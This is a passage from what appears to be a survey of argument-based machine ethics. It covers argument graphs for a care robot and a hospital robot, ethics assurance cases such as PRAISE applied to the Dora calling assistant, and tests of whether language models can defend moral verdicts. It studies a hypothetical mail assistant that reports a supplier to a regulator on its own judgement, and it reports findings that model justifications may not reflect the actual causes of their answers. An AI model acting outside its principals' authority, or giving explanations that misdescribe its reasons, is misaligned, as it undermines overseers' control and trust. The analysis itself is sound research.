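The graph explains little about why the robot warned the patient. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, so it has no defenders, in Borg and Bex's terms, that an explanation could cite. Liao and colleagues have to add, from the table, that avoiding harm outweighs the violations of the patient's good and autonomy.

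The robot didn't charge itself because warning is preferable under clause 7. Liao and colleagues explain that avoiding harm, even at some cost to autonomy, is preferable to staying ready for work. Both actions equally violate the duty to do the patient good, so that duty doesn't affect the choice. But Liao and colleagues don't mention that charging also violates the duty to minimise harm, which accounts for half of warning's two-degree advantage on that duty.

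The graph leaves other questions unanswered, such as why charging makes the robot readier when its battery is already full. The 1 in the table comes from the decision tree, and no argument supports or attacks it. The robot also cannot explain why anyone should accept clause 7, because Liao and colleagues leave the link between the clauses and the training cases to future work.

The robot can, however, argue about its perceptions. If its sensors indicate both a full battery and a low one, a separate graph can reject the full reading because the battery is behaving abnormally. The readiness gained by charging then rises to 2, but clause 7 still favours warning.

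### A hospital robot that weighs its reasons

In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) propose that a machine use the same argument structure to make a decision and to explain it. Their example is a robot that looks after up to three hospital patients. It can either answer a request or go to its charging station, where it has to stay until the battery is full. A request may be for a glass of water or for resuscitation. Requests don't specify the task, because patients might otherwise exaggerate to get served first, but the robot has the probability of each task.

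Baum and colleagues first consider a robot that simply maximises expected utility. Suppose it is beside a patient who needs resuscitation, and it has enough power to help but not to then return to its charger. If other emergencies are likely, it might expect to do more good by leaving. Some ethicists would object, and people who saw the robot leave would stop trusting it. Baum and colleagues therefore want explicit moral principles to constrain how the robot pursues its goals. They also require that it remain useful, cope with incomplete knowledge and give explanations that people can understand.

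If the robot knew what each request was for, the principles could work as a filter. The robot would have to answer urgent requests. It would have to charge if a request was not urgent and it lacked the power to deal with it and return. Otherwise it could do whichever was more useful. Since it doesn't know, Baum and colleagues have it weigh its reasons in three steps:

1. For each possible task, and each principle that would apply to it, the robot builds an argument for the options that the principle permits. The strength of the argument is the probability of the task multiplied by the weight of the principle.
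2. It adds up the strengths of the arguments for each option.
3. It adds each option's expected utility and picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose the robot's battery is low, and a request has a 10 per cent chance of being for resuscitation and a 90 per cent chance of being for water. Let the principle about urgent requests weigh 50 and the one about charging weigh 5. The moral reasons for answering then have a strength of 0.1 × 50 = 5, and those for charging 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the expected utility is 1 for answering and 2 for charging, adding it gives totals of 6 and 6.5. The robot therefore goes to charge, although the moral reasons slightly favour answering.

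Baum and colleagues add moral and practical reasons together because they think a negligible moral difference should not override a large practical one. They accept that designers then can't guarantee the robot will always attempt a rescue. For autonomous weapons and trading systems, they would want a strict filter, even if it sometimes left the system with no permitted action.

They nevertheless claim that the robot's behaviour is always justifiable. The method ensures only that some principle permits the chosen option in some possible case, and that no other option has a higher total. This is a low standard, since the case may be very improbable and the weights may be wrong.

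The graph contains supporting reasons but no attacks, so the robot can explain its choice only by comparing totals, not by citing an objection to answering the request. Baum and colleagues regard explanations as a by-product of the decision, but leave open how to extract useful ones. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts would give 1,024 possible cases, each with an argument for every principle that applied, and a patient's family would learn little from reading all those arguments.

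Later work again filters an agent's possible actions. In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), an agent learns from rewards but may choose only actions that a ranked set of moral reasons permits. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), one such reason is that a person's presence on a bridge creates an obligation not to push them into the water.

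### Cause and justification

An explanation can show what caused an action without showing that the action was justified, and vice versa. How well an explanation shows the cause depends on its relation to the system. Čyras and colleagues distinguish explanations of systems that themselves reason with arguments, explanations that completely translate other kinds of system into arguments, and explanations that only approximate those other systems.

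The hospital robot decides by its arguments, so they are part of the cause of what it does. An accurate account of them can still describe a bad decision. If the robot's designers had given the charging principle ten times the weight of the principle about emergencies, it could accurately explain why it left a dying patient. When arguments are used as a filter, they explain only why the agent ruled out certain actions. If several others remain, the learned rewards determine which one it takes.

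The care robot chooses by sorting a list and doesn't need the graph, so the arguments in the graph did not literally cause its choice. But they use the same degrees and clauses as the sorting. The graph and the sorting also give the same result in every situation where the principle orders the actions consistently, so the graph can show what the robot would have done if the patient had taken the medication. This is close to showing the cause. A proof that the results match would explain less if the arguments cited different considerations, because two programs can give the same results in every case and still work differently. Neither the proof nor the graph shows that clause 7 is a good principle.

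An explanation composed afterwards comes with no such guarantee. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a graph reconstructed from a black box might miss the system's true reasons, and suggest testing such accounts by trying to falsify their predictions. A single case is a poor test, as one of Alcaraz's examples shows. It applies the two graphs learned from decisions about whom a car should spare to the same dilemma. Both produced the same explanation for rejecting an option, that the people who would die were crossing legally. Because the graphs differ, this agreement doesn't show which of them, if either, contains the reasons behind the original decisions. When a language model writes a justification for its own answer, there is the same doubt about whether the justification describes what caused the answer.

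An explanation written afterwards may still justify the action. Suppose the mail assistant wrote to the regulator only because a message contained the word "falsified". Arguments (a), (c) and (e) would still be good reasons for the report, and the manager could use them to defend it. But the manager would be unwise to let the assistant handle the next case, because the same word in a message about a falsified expense claim might also trigger a report.

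Schmidt, Baum and colleagues (2022) argue in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* that a person needs an explanation of a system's recommendation to be responsible for a decision based on it. They focus on cases where the person and the system disagree. Suppose the care robot's overseer thinks the robot should accept the patient's refusal. If the overseer learns only that nothing attacks the argument for warning, they have no reason to change their mind and no way to find a mistake. If the robot also shows them clause 7, they can see that the clause sets no limit on violations of autonomy, and ask the ethicists whether they meant that.

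## The ethical case for deploying a system

Even if the care robot's overseer accepts clause 7 and agrees with every warning the robot has given, somebody still has to decide whether the robot should be in patients' homes at all. That decision also affects people the robot never deals with, such as the carers whose work it takes over. Engineers often justify decisions like this with an assurance case. They start with a top claim about a system, for example that it is safe enough for a stated use, and break it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence.

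Most assurance cases are about safety. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, following the Windscale fire of 1957, and the offshore oil industry did so after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion. Regulators set the goals and left operators to show how they would meet them, because detailed rules might have lagged behind the technology.

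### Toulmin's layout and Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers usually draw an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. The drawing is a tree with a goal, GSN's word for a claim, at the top. A strategy below it explains how several smaller goals together support the top one. The "solutions" at the bottom refer to items of evidence. Boxes at the side give assumptions and context, such as where people will use the system.

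GSN is based on Toulmin's layout of arguments. A real system shows how the layout works. Dora is an automated assistant that phones National Health Service patients after routine procedures such as cataract surgery. Kaas, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in conversation*, cite a study that compared its recommendations with those of an ophthalmologist who didn't know what Dora had decided. An argument from that study might run:

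- Claim: Dora is safe enough to make routine calls after cataract surgery.
- Data: it flagged 94 per cent of the patients whom the ophthalmologist would have flagged.
- Warrant: an automated call is safe enough if it flags nearly everyone a specialist would.
- Rebuttal: unless the patients it misses have the most dangerous complications.

Toulmin's layout also has a qualifier, such as "presumably", and backing, which supports the warrant. In GSN, the goal corresponds to the claim, the evidence to the data, and the strategy roughly to the warrant. But a basic GSN tree has no place for the rebuttal. An engineer who thinks of a rebuttal can add an assumption, for instance that Dora misses only minor complications, but readers may mistake that assumption for an established fact.

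### A pattern for ethical acceptability

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of tree to argue that it is ethical to use a system. The paper illustrates its template, called PRAISE, with an imaginary driverless taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within a five-mile-wide area.

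The top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose in its intended context will be ethically acceptable. "Ethically acceptable" means that affected stakeholders could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it, an idea that comes partly from Scanlon. Some actual objections may be unreasonable. For example, a rival company might object to the taxis merely because it wanted to keep its customers.

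The top claim rests directly on a claim about justice, which is that the benefits, remaining risks and constraints on autonomy are equitably distributed. Three other principles, which also come from medical ethics, provide the material for this claim. For each principle, the team preparing the case fills in a matrix, group by group:

| Principle | What the team must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
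| Beneficence | The kind, likelihood and impact of each benefit, and that someone will monitor it | Passengers can get around more easily |
| Non-maleficence | The kind, likelihood and severity of each risk, and that someone will monitor it | A taxi's cameras may invade pedestrians' privacy |
| Respect for autonomy | That the system doesn't unduly nudge or deceive people, responds to considerations they would endorse, and lets them consent and intervene | A lone passenger at night may not want the taxi to pick up a drunk stag party |

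The groups are the passengers, other people in the area, the workers who build and run the taxis, the developer, the operator and the city council. The autonomy matrix covers only people in close contact with the system. A fifth principle, transparency, requires the team to give information that is sufficient, true, relevant and clear, so that others can check the rest of the case.

Luke Munn calls ethical principles for AI meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. PRAISE partly answers the first two complaints because it defines its terms and requires engineers to attach evidence to them. But it is still toothless unless a regulator or a customer refuses systems that lack a good case.

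### One branch, down to the evidence

Porter and colleagues suggest that the taxis, which would be energy-efficient, might improve the air for local residents. The branch of the tree for this benefit runs as follows:

1. The use of the taxis is ethically acceptable.
2. Their benefits, risks and constraints on autonomy are equitably distributed.
3. The taxis benefit the groups identified.
4. Residents get cleaner air.
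5. The team has identified this benefit correctly, meaning its kind (environmental), its likelihood and its impact.
6. Residents will go on receiving it for as long as the service runs.

Claims 5 and 6 need evidence. To assess likelihood, the team could use trial measurements. To assess impact, it could ask residents how much cleaner air would matter to them, although Porter and colleagues consider how to measure impact an open question. Claim 6 needs continued monitoring after the service starts.

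Since the taxis are imaginary, the branch ends in descriptions of evidence that somebody would have to collect. Kaas and colleagues had real evidence when they applied PRAISE to Dora in four workshops. The claim that Dora is convenient for patients rests on a survey of 170 people with an average age of 76, who gave a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it. A separate review of 1,015 consecutive calls supports the claim that Dora frees clinical time. Of the 742 patients who answered and completed the call, 445 no longer needed an appointment with a clinician.

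The other 273 patients didn't answer or didn't finish. They may include many of the people Kaas and colleagues worry about, such as those uncomfortable on the telephone. A survey of satisfied users gives little information about them. A claim about "patients" can be well supported for most but false for some, so the choice of groups affects what the evidence appears to show.

### Arguing that the distribution is fair

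With the three matrices complete, the team argues for justice in three steps. It first rules out what the ethicist Sven Ove Hansson calls problematic role combinations. No group may bear risk without benefit, any group that bears risk for minimal benefit must be compensated, and nobody at risk may have their autonomy unduly constrained. If the taxis put pedestrians at risk without benefiting them, the city must not deploy the taxis until this changes.

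The team then checks that the system won't entrench existing inequalities. The taxis might be convenient for most passengers but inaccessible to disabled ones, or they might force poorer residents to travel further for affordable transport.

Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups look for a distribution they can all endorse. They use reflective equilibrium, a procedure associated with John Rawls in which people move back and forth between their judgements about the case, general principles and practical facts, adjusting each until they fit together. In the example, the parties might agree to the taxis if the council publishes air-quality data and reconsiders the service when air quality falls below a threshold, and if human taxi drivers get retraining or other work.

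In Dora's case, these steps drew attention to the clinicians. Individual clinicians have little say in a hospital's decision to use Dora, but they might still be blamed for its mistakes. Dora might free them for more interesting work, but it might also leave them with only the difficult patients and exhaust them sooner. Kaas and colleagues suggested clarifying who is responsible for errors and giving patients the choice of a human caller.

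They found no clear case of a problematic role combination, provided that the limits on clinicians' autonomy are not "undue". This finding may be too generous. Porter and colleagues quote Hansson's rule that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits", and the benefits to clinicians were still largely hypothetical. Some of the risks were hypothetical too, but the clinicians' lack of a say was real. The workshops still count in favour of PRAISE, because an ordinary safety case for Dora would have concentrated on harm to patients.

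### Newer cases and patterns

Habli and colleagues have since made PRAISE the top layer of a larger safety case. The layer below it contains arguments about the safety of the whole system in its setting, and the next contains arguments about the AI model inside that system. This structure is partly a response to safety cases for the most advanced general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, reports that such cases are now prominent in leading developers' safety policies. Habli and colleagues object that these cases usually focus on whether a model has dangerous capabilities, without considering where people will use it. For example, a model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still run a telephone service that works badly for deaf patients.

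Other researchers start from the stakeholders instead of a fixed list of principles. *E-LENS* (2025) derives the claims of an ethics case from users' requirements. This keeps the case close to what users asked for, but the pedestrians in the taxi example are not users, so their requirements would have to be included some other way.

The Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance platform, an open-source tool from the Alan Turing Institute and the University of York, lets teams build cases around principles they choose. In one example, from *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, developers of software that measures scarring in images of the heart began a case that their tool was fair. To support a claim of non-discrimination, they could cite the fact that 42 per cent of the people in their data were female. Drawing the case as a tree showed them that they lacked the data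 to check accuracy for other groups, such as elderly patients, and they said that the case was incomplete.

Teams also use the method for claims that are only indirectly ethical. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies it to a digital twin of British airspace, a computer model that imitates the real air traffic. The top claim is about how faithful the model is.

### Evidence on one side only

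A team that wants to deploy a system and must fill in a tree of claims in its favour will naturally look for evidence that the claims are true, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias. The standard example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. The official review found that those responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, since it had flown for decades.

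An ethical case is probably more vulnerable than a safety case because it is harder to prove wrong. No event refutes a claim that a distribution is equitable the way a burning aircraft refutes a claim of safety. The team that applied PRAISE to Dora also had an interest in the result. Three of the six authors worked for Dora's developer, and the others came from the university where PRAISE originated. Kaas and colleagues planned to bring in patients' representatives and frontline clinicians later.

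One remedy is to write the objections into the case. Safety engineers call a recorded doubt a defeater, although it may turn out to defeat nothing. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types, which match the three kinds of attack in an argument graph. Against the claim that the taxis will give residents cleaner air, they might be:

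- Rebutting: the air will get worse, because the taxis will draw people away from the buses and add to the traffic.
- Undermining: the measurements are unreliable, because someone put the sensors in a park.
- Undercutting: the air did get cleaner during the trial, but the council had closed a road to lorries that month.

Eliminative argumentation is built around such doubts. The team tries to remove each one with further evidence or argument, and records any that remain. Later versions of GSN also allow such challenges, which gives Toulmin's rebuttal a place in the tree. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) think the best defence against bias is vigorous, sceptical debate, and a list of defeaters and replies preserves that debate for the next reviewer.

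*Assurance 2.0* (2020) also recommends asking how far each item of evidence would support the opposite claim. A simple way to do this is to divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose clean readings have a probability of 0.9 if the taxis help and, because of the road closure, 0.8 if they don't. The ratio is about 1.1, so the readings barely support the claim. In an ordinary month, the probability of clean readings if the taxis don't help might be 0.3, which would make the ratio 3.

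Both methods depend on somebody thinking of the right doubts. Some engineers express confidence in a claim as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. A team that answers the doubts about the sensors and the road but not the one about the buses scores two out of three, but it would have scored two out of two if it had never thought of the buses. A team can also pad its list with doubts that are easy to answer, which *Defeater Cards* (2026) calls "confidence-inflating" defeaters. The paper proposes a standard card for each doubt that records its rationale, the assumptions behind it and its severity. The rationale is especially useful when the team dismisses a doubt, because a reviewer can check the reasoning.

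There is little evidence that recording doubts improves review. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) cites several reports of practitioners using defeaters, or recorded doubts, to counter confirmation bias in cases for real systems, so the method is at least workable. A team may still be reluctant to write down doubts that a critic could use against it, so regulators have good reason to require them. Published cases often leave doubts out. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a search of papers from 2004 to 2024 that often found partial cases with no defeaters.

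Language models can now supply doubts that a team has missed. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 model-generated doubts, called defeaters, about the safety cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. Reviewers gave each component of a defeater 0 if it was absent, 1 if it was generic and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. High scores show that a doubt is well constructed, but showing that doubts improve review would require comparing reviewers who had them with reviewers who didn't, and counting the real faults each group found. Habli and colleagues concede that safety cases themselves also lack conclusive evidence that they work, and that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible.

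Another remedy is to publish the case. The Turing Institute's report on digital health argues that open criticism makes it harder to use a case for "ethics-washing", in which a company selects evidence to make a project look more ethical than it is. The platform lets teams share their cases publicly and comment on individual claims. The report accepts that privacy and intellectual property will sometimes prevent publication. Companies with weak cases will presumably be more likely to give those reasons for not publishing.

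### How much benefit justifies a risk

Suppose a team has done all this well. It expects the taxis to prevent ten serious injuries a year among passengers who would otherwise have driven, and to cause two among pedestrians who never use them. The pedestrians also benefit from cleaner air. Good evidence supports every figure, and no doubts remain. Someone who judges by the total number of injuries will approve of the taxis, while someone who thinks it wrong to endanger bystanders for the sake of passengers may not. The tree shows this disagreement clearly but contains nothing that would settle it.

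Safety engineers can often avoid this problem by agreeing on thresholds. In an example from Habli and colleagues, a satellite that detects wildfires must identify 95 per cent of the active fires it photographs, and may raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. No such thresholds exist for anxiety or loss of autonomy. Kaas and colleagues add that people who could measure each benefit and risk separately would still have no common scale for comparing a patient's health with a clinician's professional skill.

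PRAISE therefore leaves the comparison to the people who take part in the final discussion. Porter and colleagues considered asking them to reason as if they didn't know which group they belonged to, but thought this unrealistic. They recommend that the most vulnerable groups be adequately represented, and that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep the discussion to what everyone could accept. These precautions are sensible, but the evidence that the distribution is equitable is then largely that these participants agreed to it, and another group might have agreed to something else.

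Somebody also has to decide whose interests count. Porter and colleagues ask whether a case for the taxis should include the people who mine the minerals, the workers who label training images, and future generations. They give no general answer but warn that a narrow scope can become wilful blindness.

The mail assistant raises the opposite difficulty. In an ethical case for using it, the managers who falsified the supplier's safety tests are an affected group. They may lose their jobs because of the assistant and gain nothing, and under the first step towards justice, no group may bear only risk. Taken literally, this rule would let them block the assistant or demand compensation. But they could not reasonably object to being exposed, so the firm can treat that risk as justified and leave it out of the matrix. The employee who wrote to the firm about the tests may also lose their job, and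 the firm has to decide whether that risk is justified too.

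## Testing whether language models can defend their moral verdicts

If a language model runs the mail assistant, an ethical case for using the assistant needs evidence that the model reasons well about disclosure. Counting the model's right answers to moral problems works as a test when the problems are easy, but the firm mostly needs to know how the model handles hard ones, such as whether to report the supplier, and nobody has an answer key for those. A model can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, yet most tests check only the final verdict, as Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues point out in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025).

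Moor suggested asking the machine to justify itself. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, add a way to grade the justification. They let a model reach any verdict, ask it the critical questions that apply to its argument, and score its answers. A utilitarian and a Kantian defence could both get full marks.

### Govier's three conditions

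The marking scheme comes from the philosopher Trudy Govier. On her account, an argument is cogent if it meets three conditions:

- Acceptability: it is reasonable to believe the premises.
- Relevance: the premises bear on the conclusion.
- Good grounds: the premises together give enough reason to accept the conclusion.

Suppose someone argues that the supplier falsified its tests. The premise that three former employees have confessed is unacceptable if nothing in the mail mentions them. The premise that the managers drive expensive cars may be true but is irrelevant. The premise that one message contains the word "falsified" is true and relevant, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. An argument that fails the second condition also fails the third, because irrelevant premises can't supply good grounds. An argument can also fail only the third condition, which is the hardest to meet.

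### Four phases

Henselmans and colleagues took 200 dilemmas from MoralChoice, an existing collection, using only the part in which neither action is clearly better. They left out the two actions that MoralChoice lists for each dilemma, so that models could answer freely. The test then has four phases:

1. The model gives a verdict. The experimenters keep two texts, the reasoning it produced before the verdict and the justification it presents to the reader.
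2. A judge model identifies the main argument scheme in each text and rewords that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions, once in defence of its reasoning and once in defence of its justification.
4. Two judge models score each defence.

In the second phase, the judge normally chooses from thirteen of Walton's schemes, including arguments from consequences, from established rule and from analogy. If none fits, it can choose from about 45 others. An argument for reporting the supplier to protect life would probably be value-based practical reasoning, which connects an action to a goal and a value. The model's defence might then have to address whether telling the firm's safety officer would protect people just as well.

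In the fourth phase, each judge marks every answer on each of Govier's conditions, giving 1 if the answer doesn't meet the condition, 2 if it partly does and 3 if it fully does. The judge then marks the whole defence for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. If any of these marks is 1, the defence fails. For averages, marks of 1, 2 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 1. The judges also record whether the model kept a stable position, but this doesn't count towards failure.

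Nine models, with two texts each for 200 dilemmas and two judges scoring every text, would give 7,200 scores. OpenAI encrypts GPT-5.4's reasoning, so 400 of these scores are missing, and refusals and technical faults removed another 22. That leaves 6,778 scores, two for each defence.

### Which defences failed

The judges failed 18.2 per cent of the defences. The last column of the table gives the share of dilemmas where a model used the same scheme in its reasoning and its justification.

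| Model | Failed (%) | Average score | Same scheme (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.0 | 0.89 | Not known |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3.3 | 0.80 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.3 | 0.79 | 78.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 7.5 | 0.80 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 0.75 | 79.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11.3 | 0.83 | 77.0 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 12.8 | 0.74 | 66.5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.6 | 0.71 | 58.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.8 | 0.79 | 62.5 |

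Llama and Claude account for about two-thirds of the failures. Llama's result is partly due to a technical fault. The model often left out the tag that marked its answer, so the program treated its whole response as reasoning. Claude failed more than ten times as often as DeepSeek, but their average scores are the same.

Nearly all the failures, for every model, concerned good grounds or sufficiency. Hedging explains the failures better than length does. Defences with weak grounds used words such as "might" and "perhaps" 13.4 times per thousand words, against 8.8 in the rest. Phrases of personal doubt, such as "I think" or "unclear", appeared in 27 per cent of them, against 19 per cent of the rest. The answers with the weakest grounds were about as long as those with the strongest (medians of 738 and 767 words). Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument in only 2.1 per cent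 of the scored defences. More often they kept the verdict but narrowed it.

This pattern follows partly from Govier's conditions. "The parts may be dangerous" is easier to accept than "the parts are dangerous", but it gives less reason to call the regulator. Claude's answers averaged about 0.95 for acceptability and DeepSeek's about 0.77, yet Claude's defences failed on sufficiency about half the time. GPT-5.4 did well on both, so a model can be careful and still give enough support for its verdict.

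### The cost of conceding a point

Suppose the model has recommended going to the regulator, and someone then raises the question about the safety officer. The model replies that it should tell the safety officer first, provided that person is honest and prompt. The objection is a good one, so a manager would probably want an assistant that could change its answer in this way. But the marking records that the model narrowed its original claim without assessing whether the change was justified, so a model that simply insisted on the regulator might score higher.

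Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They searched the defences for open concessions such as "you're right", but 96.7 per cent contained none, so the search couldn't separate honest concessions from evasive ones. They propose a test in which the model has a role and answers to someone its decision affects, who can accept or reject a concession. For now, a low score for hedging is ambiguous, because the experimenters chose these dilemmas for being unclear, and some doubt about an unclear case seems right.

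### Judges that also take the test

Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the schemes, worded the questions and scored the answers, and was also tested. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own writing, which is the usual concern when a model scores itself. It scored its own answers harshly, and GPT-5.4 judged Claude's defences insufficient at nearly the same rate.

The judges agreed in 89.6 per cent of cases on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the other 352. Some of that agreement could be chance, because most defences pass. Two judges who each failed 18 per cent of defences at random would still agree about 70 per cent of the time. The real judges also agreed most on models with few failed defences. They disagreed about 29 per cent of Claude's defences and 30 per cent of Llama's, but less than 5 per cent of those from every other model.

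GPT-5.4 ranked first and was also one of the two judges. Claude, the other judge, also found almost no failures in GPT-5.4's answers, which suggests that GPT-5.4 didn't rank first just by favouring itself. A bias shared by both judges is harder to rule out, because both are language models and may overrate confident, orderly prose. People reviewed only the cases where the judges disagreed, so nobody would have caught a mistake that both judges made.

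### Reasoning and justification

Henselmans and colleagues found that models defended their reasoning slightly better than their justifications, even though they write the justifications for a reader. In 3,182 paired comparisons from the eight models with readable reasoning, defences of the reasoning scored higher on every measure except the relevance of individual answers, where nearly every answer got full marks. The largest difference was 0.037, equivalent to one step on the three-point scale in about one score out of fourteen.

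Henselmans and colleagues suggest that when a model reasons without a reader, it lists drawbacks and trade-offs, then leaves many of them out of the polished version. This is plausible, but the procedure may also have produced the gap. Models usually can't see their earlier reasoning, so the experimenters pasted it back in before questioning them about it. A model defending its reasoning could therefore consult both texts, while a model defending its justification had only the justification. Length alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Claude's reasoning text was shorter than its justification and still did better. Pasting the justification back in the same way would help test whether models did better only because they had more of their earlier writing to consult.

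For Claude and Gemini, the "reasoning" was a summary generated by the provider rather than the model's own text. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which tests models on 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, does not score such summaries because they may not faithfully reflect the original reasoning. Dropping Claude and Gemini wouldn't reverse the result, since the other six models lean the same way.

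The second comparison is between the schemes used in the reasoning and those used in the justifications. These differed on at least a fifth of the dilemmas for every model with readable reasoning. Value-based practical reasoning was the most common scheme in both texts, but its share fell from about 72 per cent in the reasoning to 67 per cent in the justifications, while arguments from consequences rose from about 8 to 16 per cent. For example, a model might weigh life against confidentiality in its reasoning, then tell the manager only that people will get hurt. Someone who read only the justifications would overestimate how often these models reason from consequences.

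How much this matters depends on how different the two schemes are. Value-based practical reasoning includes an action's consequences and adds the value they promote. If a model leaves out the value when it writes for a reader, the judge may record a different scheme even though the reason is the same. Some of the other differences may be noise, since a single judge did all the labelling, but random errors would be unlikely to double one scheme's share.

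### Whether explanations reflect reasons

Henselmans and colleagues take their results as evidence that models don't merely imitate moral argument, since an imitation should fail when someone questions its steps. The results are some evidence of this, but Walton's critical questions are published and fairly general, so a model that can imitate a good argument may also be able to imitate good answers to them.

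In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) favour the imitation view. They gave six classic dilemmas to thirteen models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and had a judge model sort more than 600 responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. The lowest stages appeal to punishment and self-interest, the middle ones to social expectations and rules, and the highest (5 and 6) to abstract principles. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86 per cent of the models' responses, compared with about 20 per cent for people. The stage hardly changed between dilemmas. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to sound morally mature without going through the development that the stages describe.

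But a model can discuss lying and theft in different ways and still appeal to principles both times, so scoring at the same Kohlberg stage on both doesn't show that it ignores the dilemma. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their argument could be circular, because developers train models to talk about rights and dignity, as people do at Kohlberg's highest stages.

Their more direct evidence compares the models' reasons with their choices. The two were broadly in line (Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, was 0.61). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues associate with lower stages. This too is hard to interpret, because people can make the same choice for reasons at any stage. One person may refuse to steal a drug for fear of prison, and another out of respect for property.

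*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compares models' reasons with people's. Three annotators judged each of 500 short cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict 88 to 89 per cent of the time. The models' reasons matched the annotators' less well. In one case, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. The two annotators' answer is better, because the driver of a stolen car still owes the toll.

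Machidon and colleagues also measured how far people and models chose the same moral principles, by dividing the number of principles both selected by the number either selected. The overlap between people and models was 0.235 for cases about excuses and 0.350 for everyday wrongdoing. Between two human annotators, it was 0.265 and 0.420, so models differ from people in their stated principles only a little more than people differ from one another. The difference was clearer in cases like the toll-booth one, where models often condemned the situation instead of assessing whether the excuse was relevant. Machidon and colleagues note that none of these results show what caused the verdicts.

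An experiment that changes a model's reasoning and measures how the model then acts gives better evidence about causes. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes two models, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3, that sometimes act against their own moral judgement. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting reduced their norm-breaking choices more than a non-moral task of the same length did. Llama-3.1 broke norms about 30 per cent as often as it did after the non-moral task, and OLMo-3 about 72 per cent as often. The reasoning therefore affected the models' choices, although in OLMo-3 naming the norm alone produced about a third of the effect.

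The way an evaluator poses a question can also understate a model's ability. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, return to an earlier test for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Open-ended answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 68 and 72 per cent. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists themselves, they captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points. This is a fair objection to the original scores, but the small model Llama 3.1 8B captured 86.2 per cent, more than Gemini, so the new task may mostly favour long lists. Moral reasoning also requires weighing the considerations identified, which Zhu and Lazar agree is a different task.

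### Whether verdicts stay the same

A model could defend a verdict well and later defend the opposite verdict equally well, so several studies reword a dilemma and check whether the verdict changes.

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report contradiction rates of up to 78 per cent in tests of three small language models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each of four scenarios, they gave the models three prompts in the spirit of each of three ethical theories, making 36 prompts in total. People and a language model translated the answers into logical formulas, and the researchers looked for conflicts between pairs of answers.

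The 78 per cent is seven pairs out of nine, in a single scenario under a single theory. Over all four scenarios, the results give conflicts in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics, or 25, 19 and 8 per cent. (The paper's averages for the last two, 22 and 14 per cent, don't match its own scores.)

Even these rates may be too high. The scenario behind the 78 per cent concerns a woman with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. One prompt describes lying to her as breaking a universal duty, and another describes telling her the truth as putting a rule above protecting her. Both then include the question "Is this morally correct?", which therefore refers to opposite acts. In the worked example, the morality of the choice depends on motives and consequences in one answer, and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. Nokhiz and colleagues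 count this as a conflict because the two tests differ, but both answers could be true.

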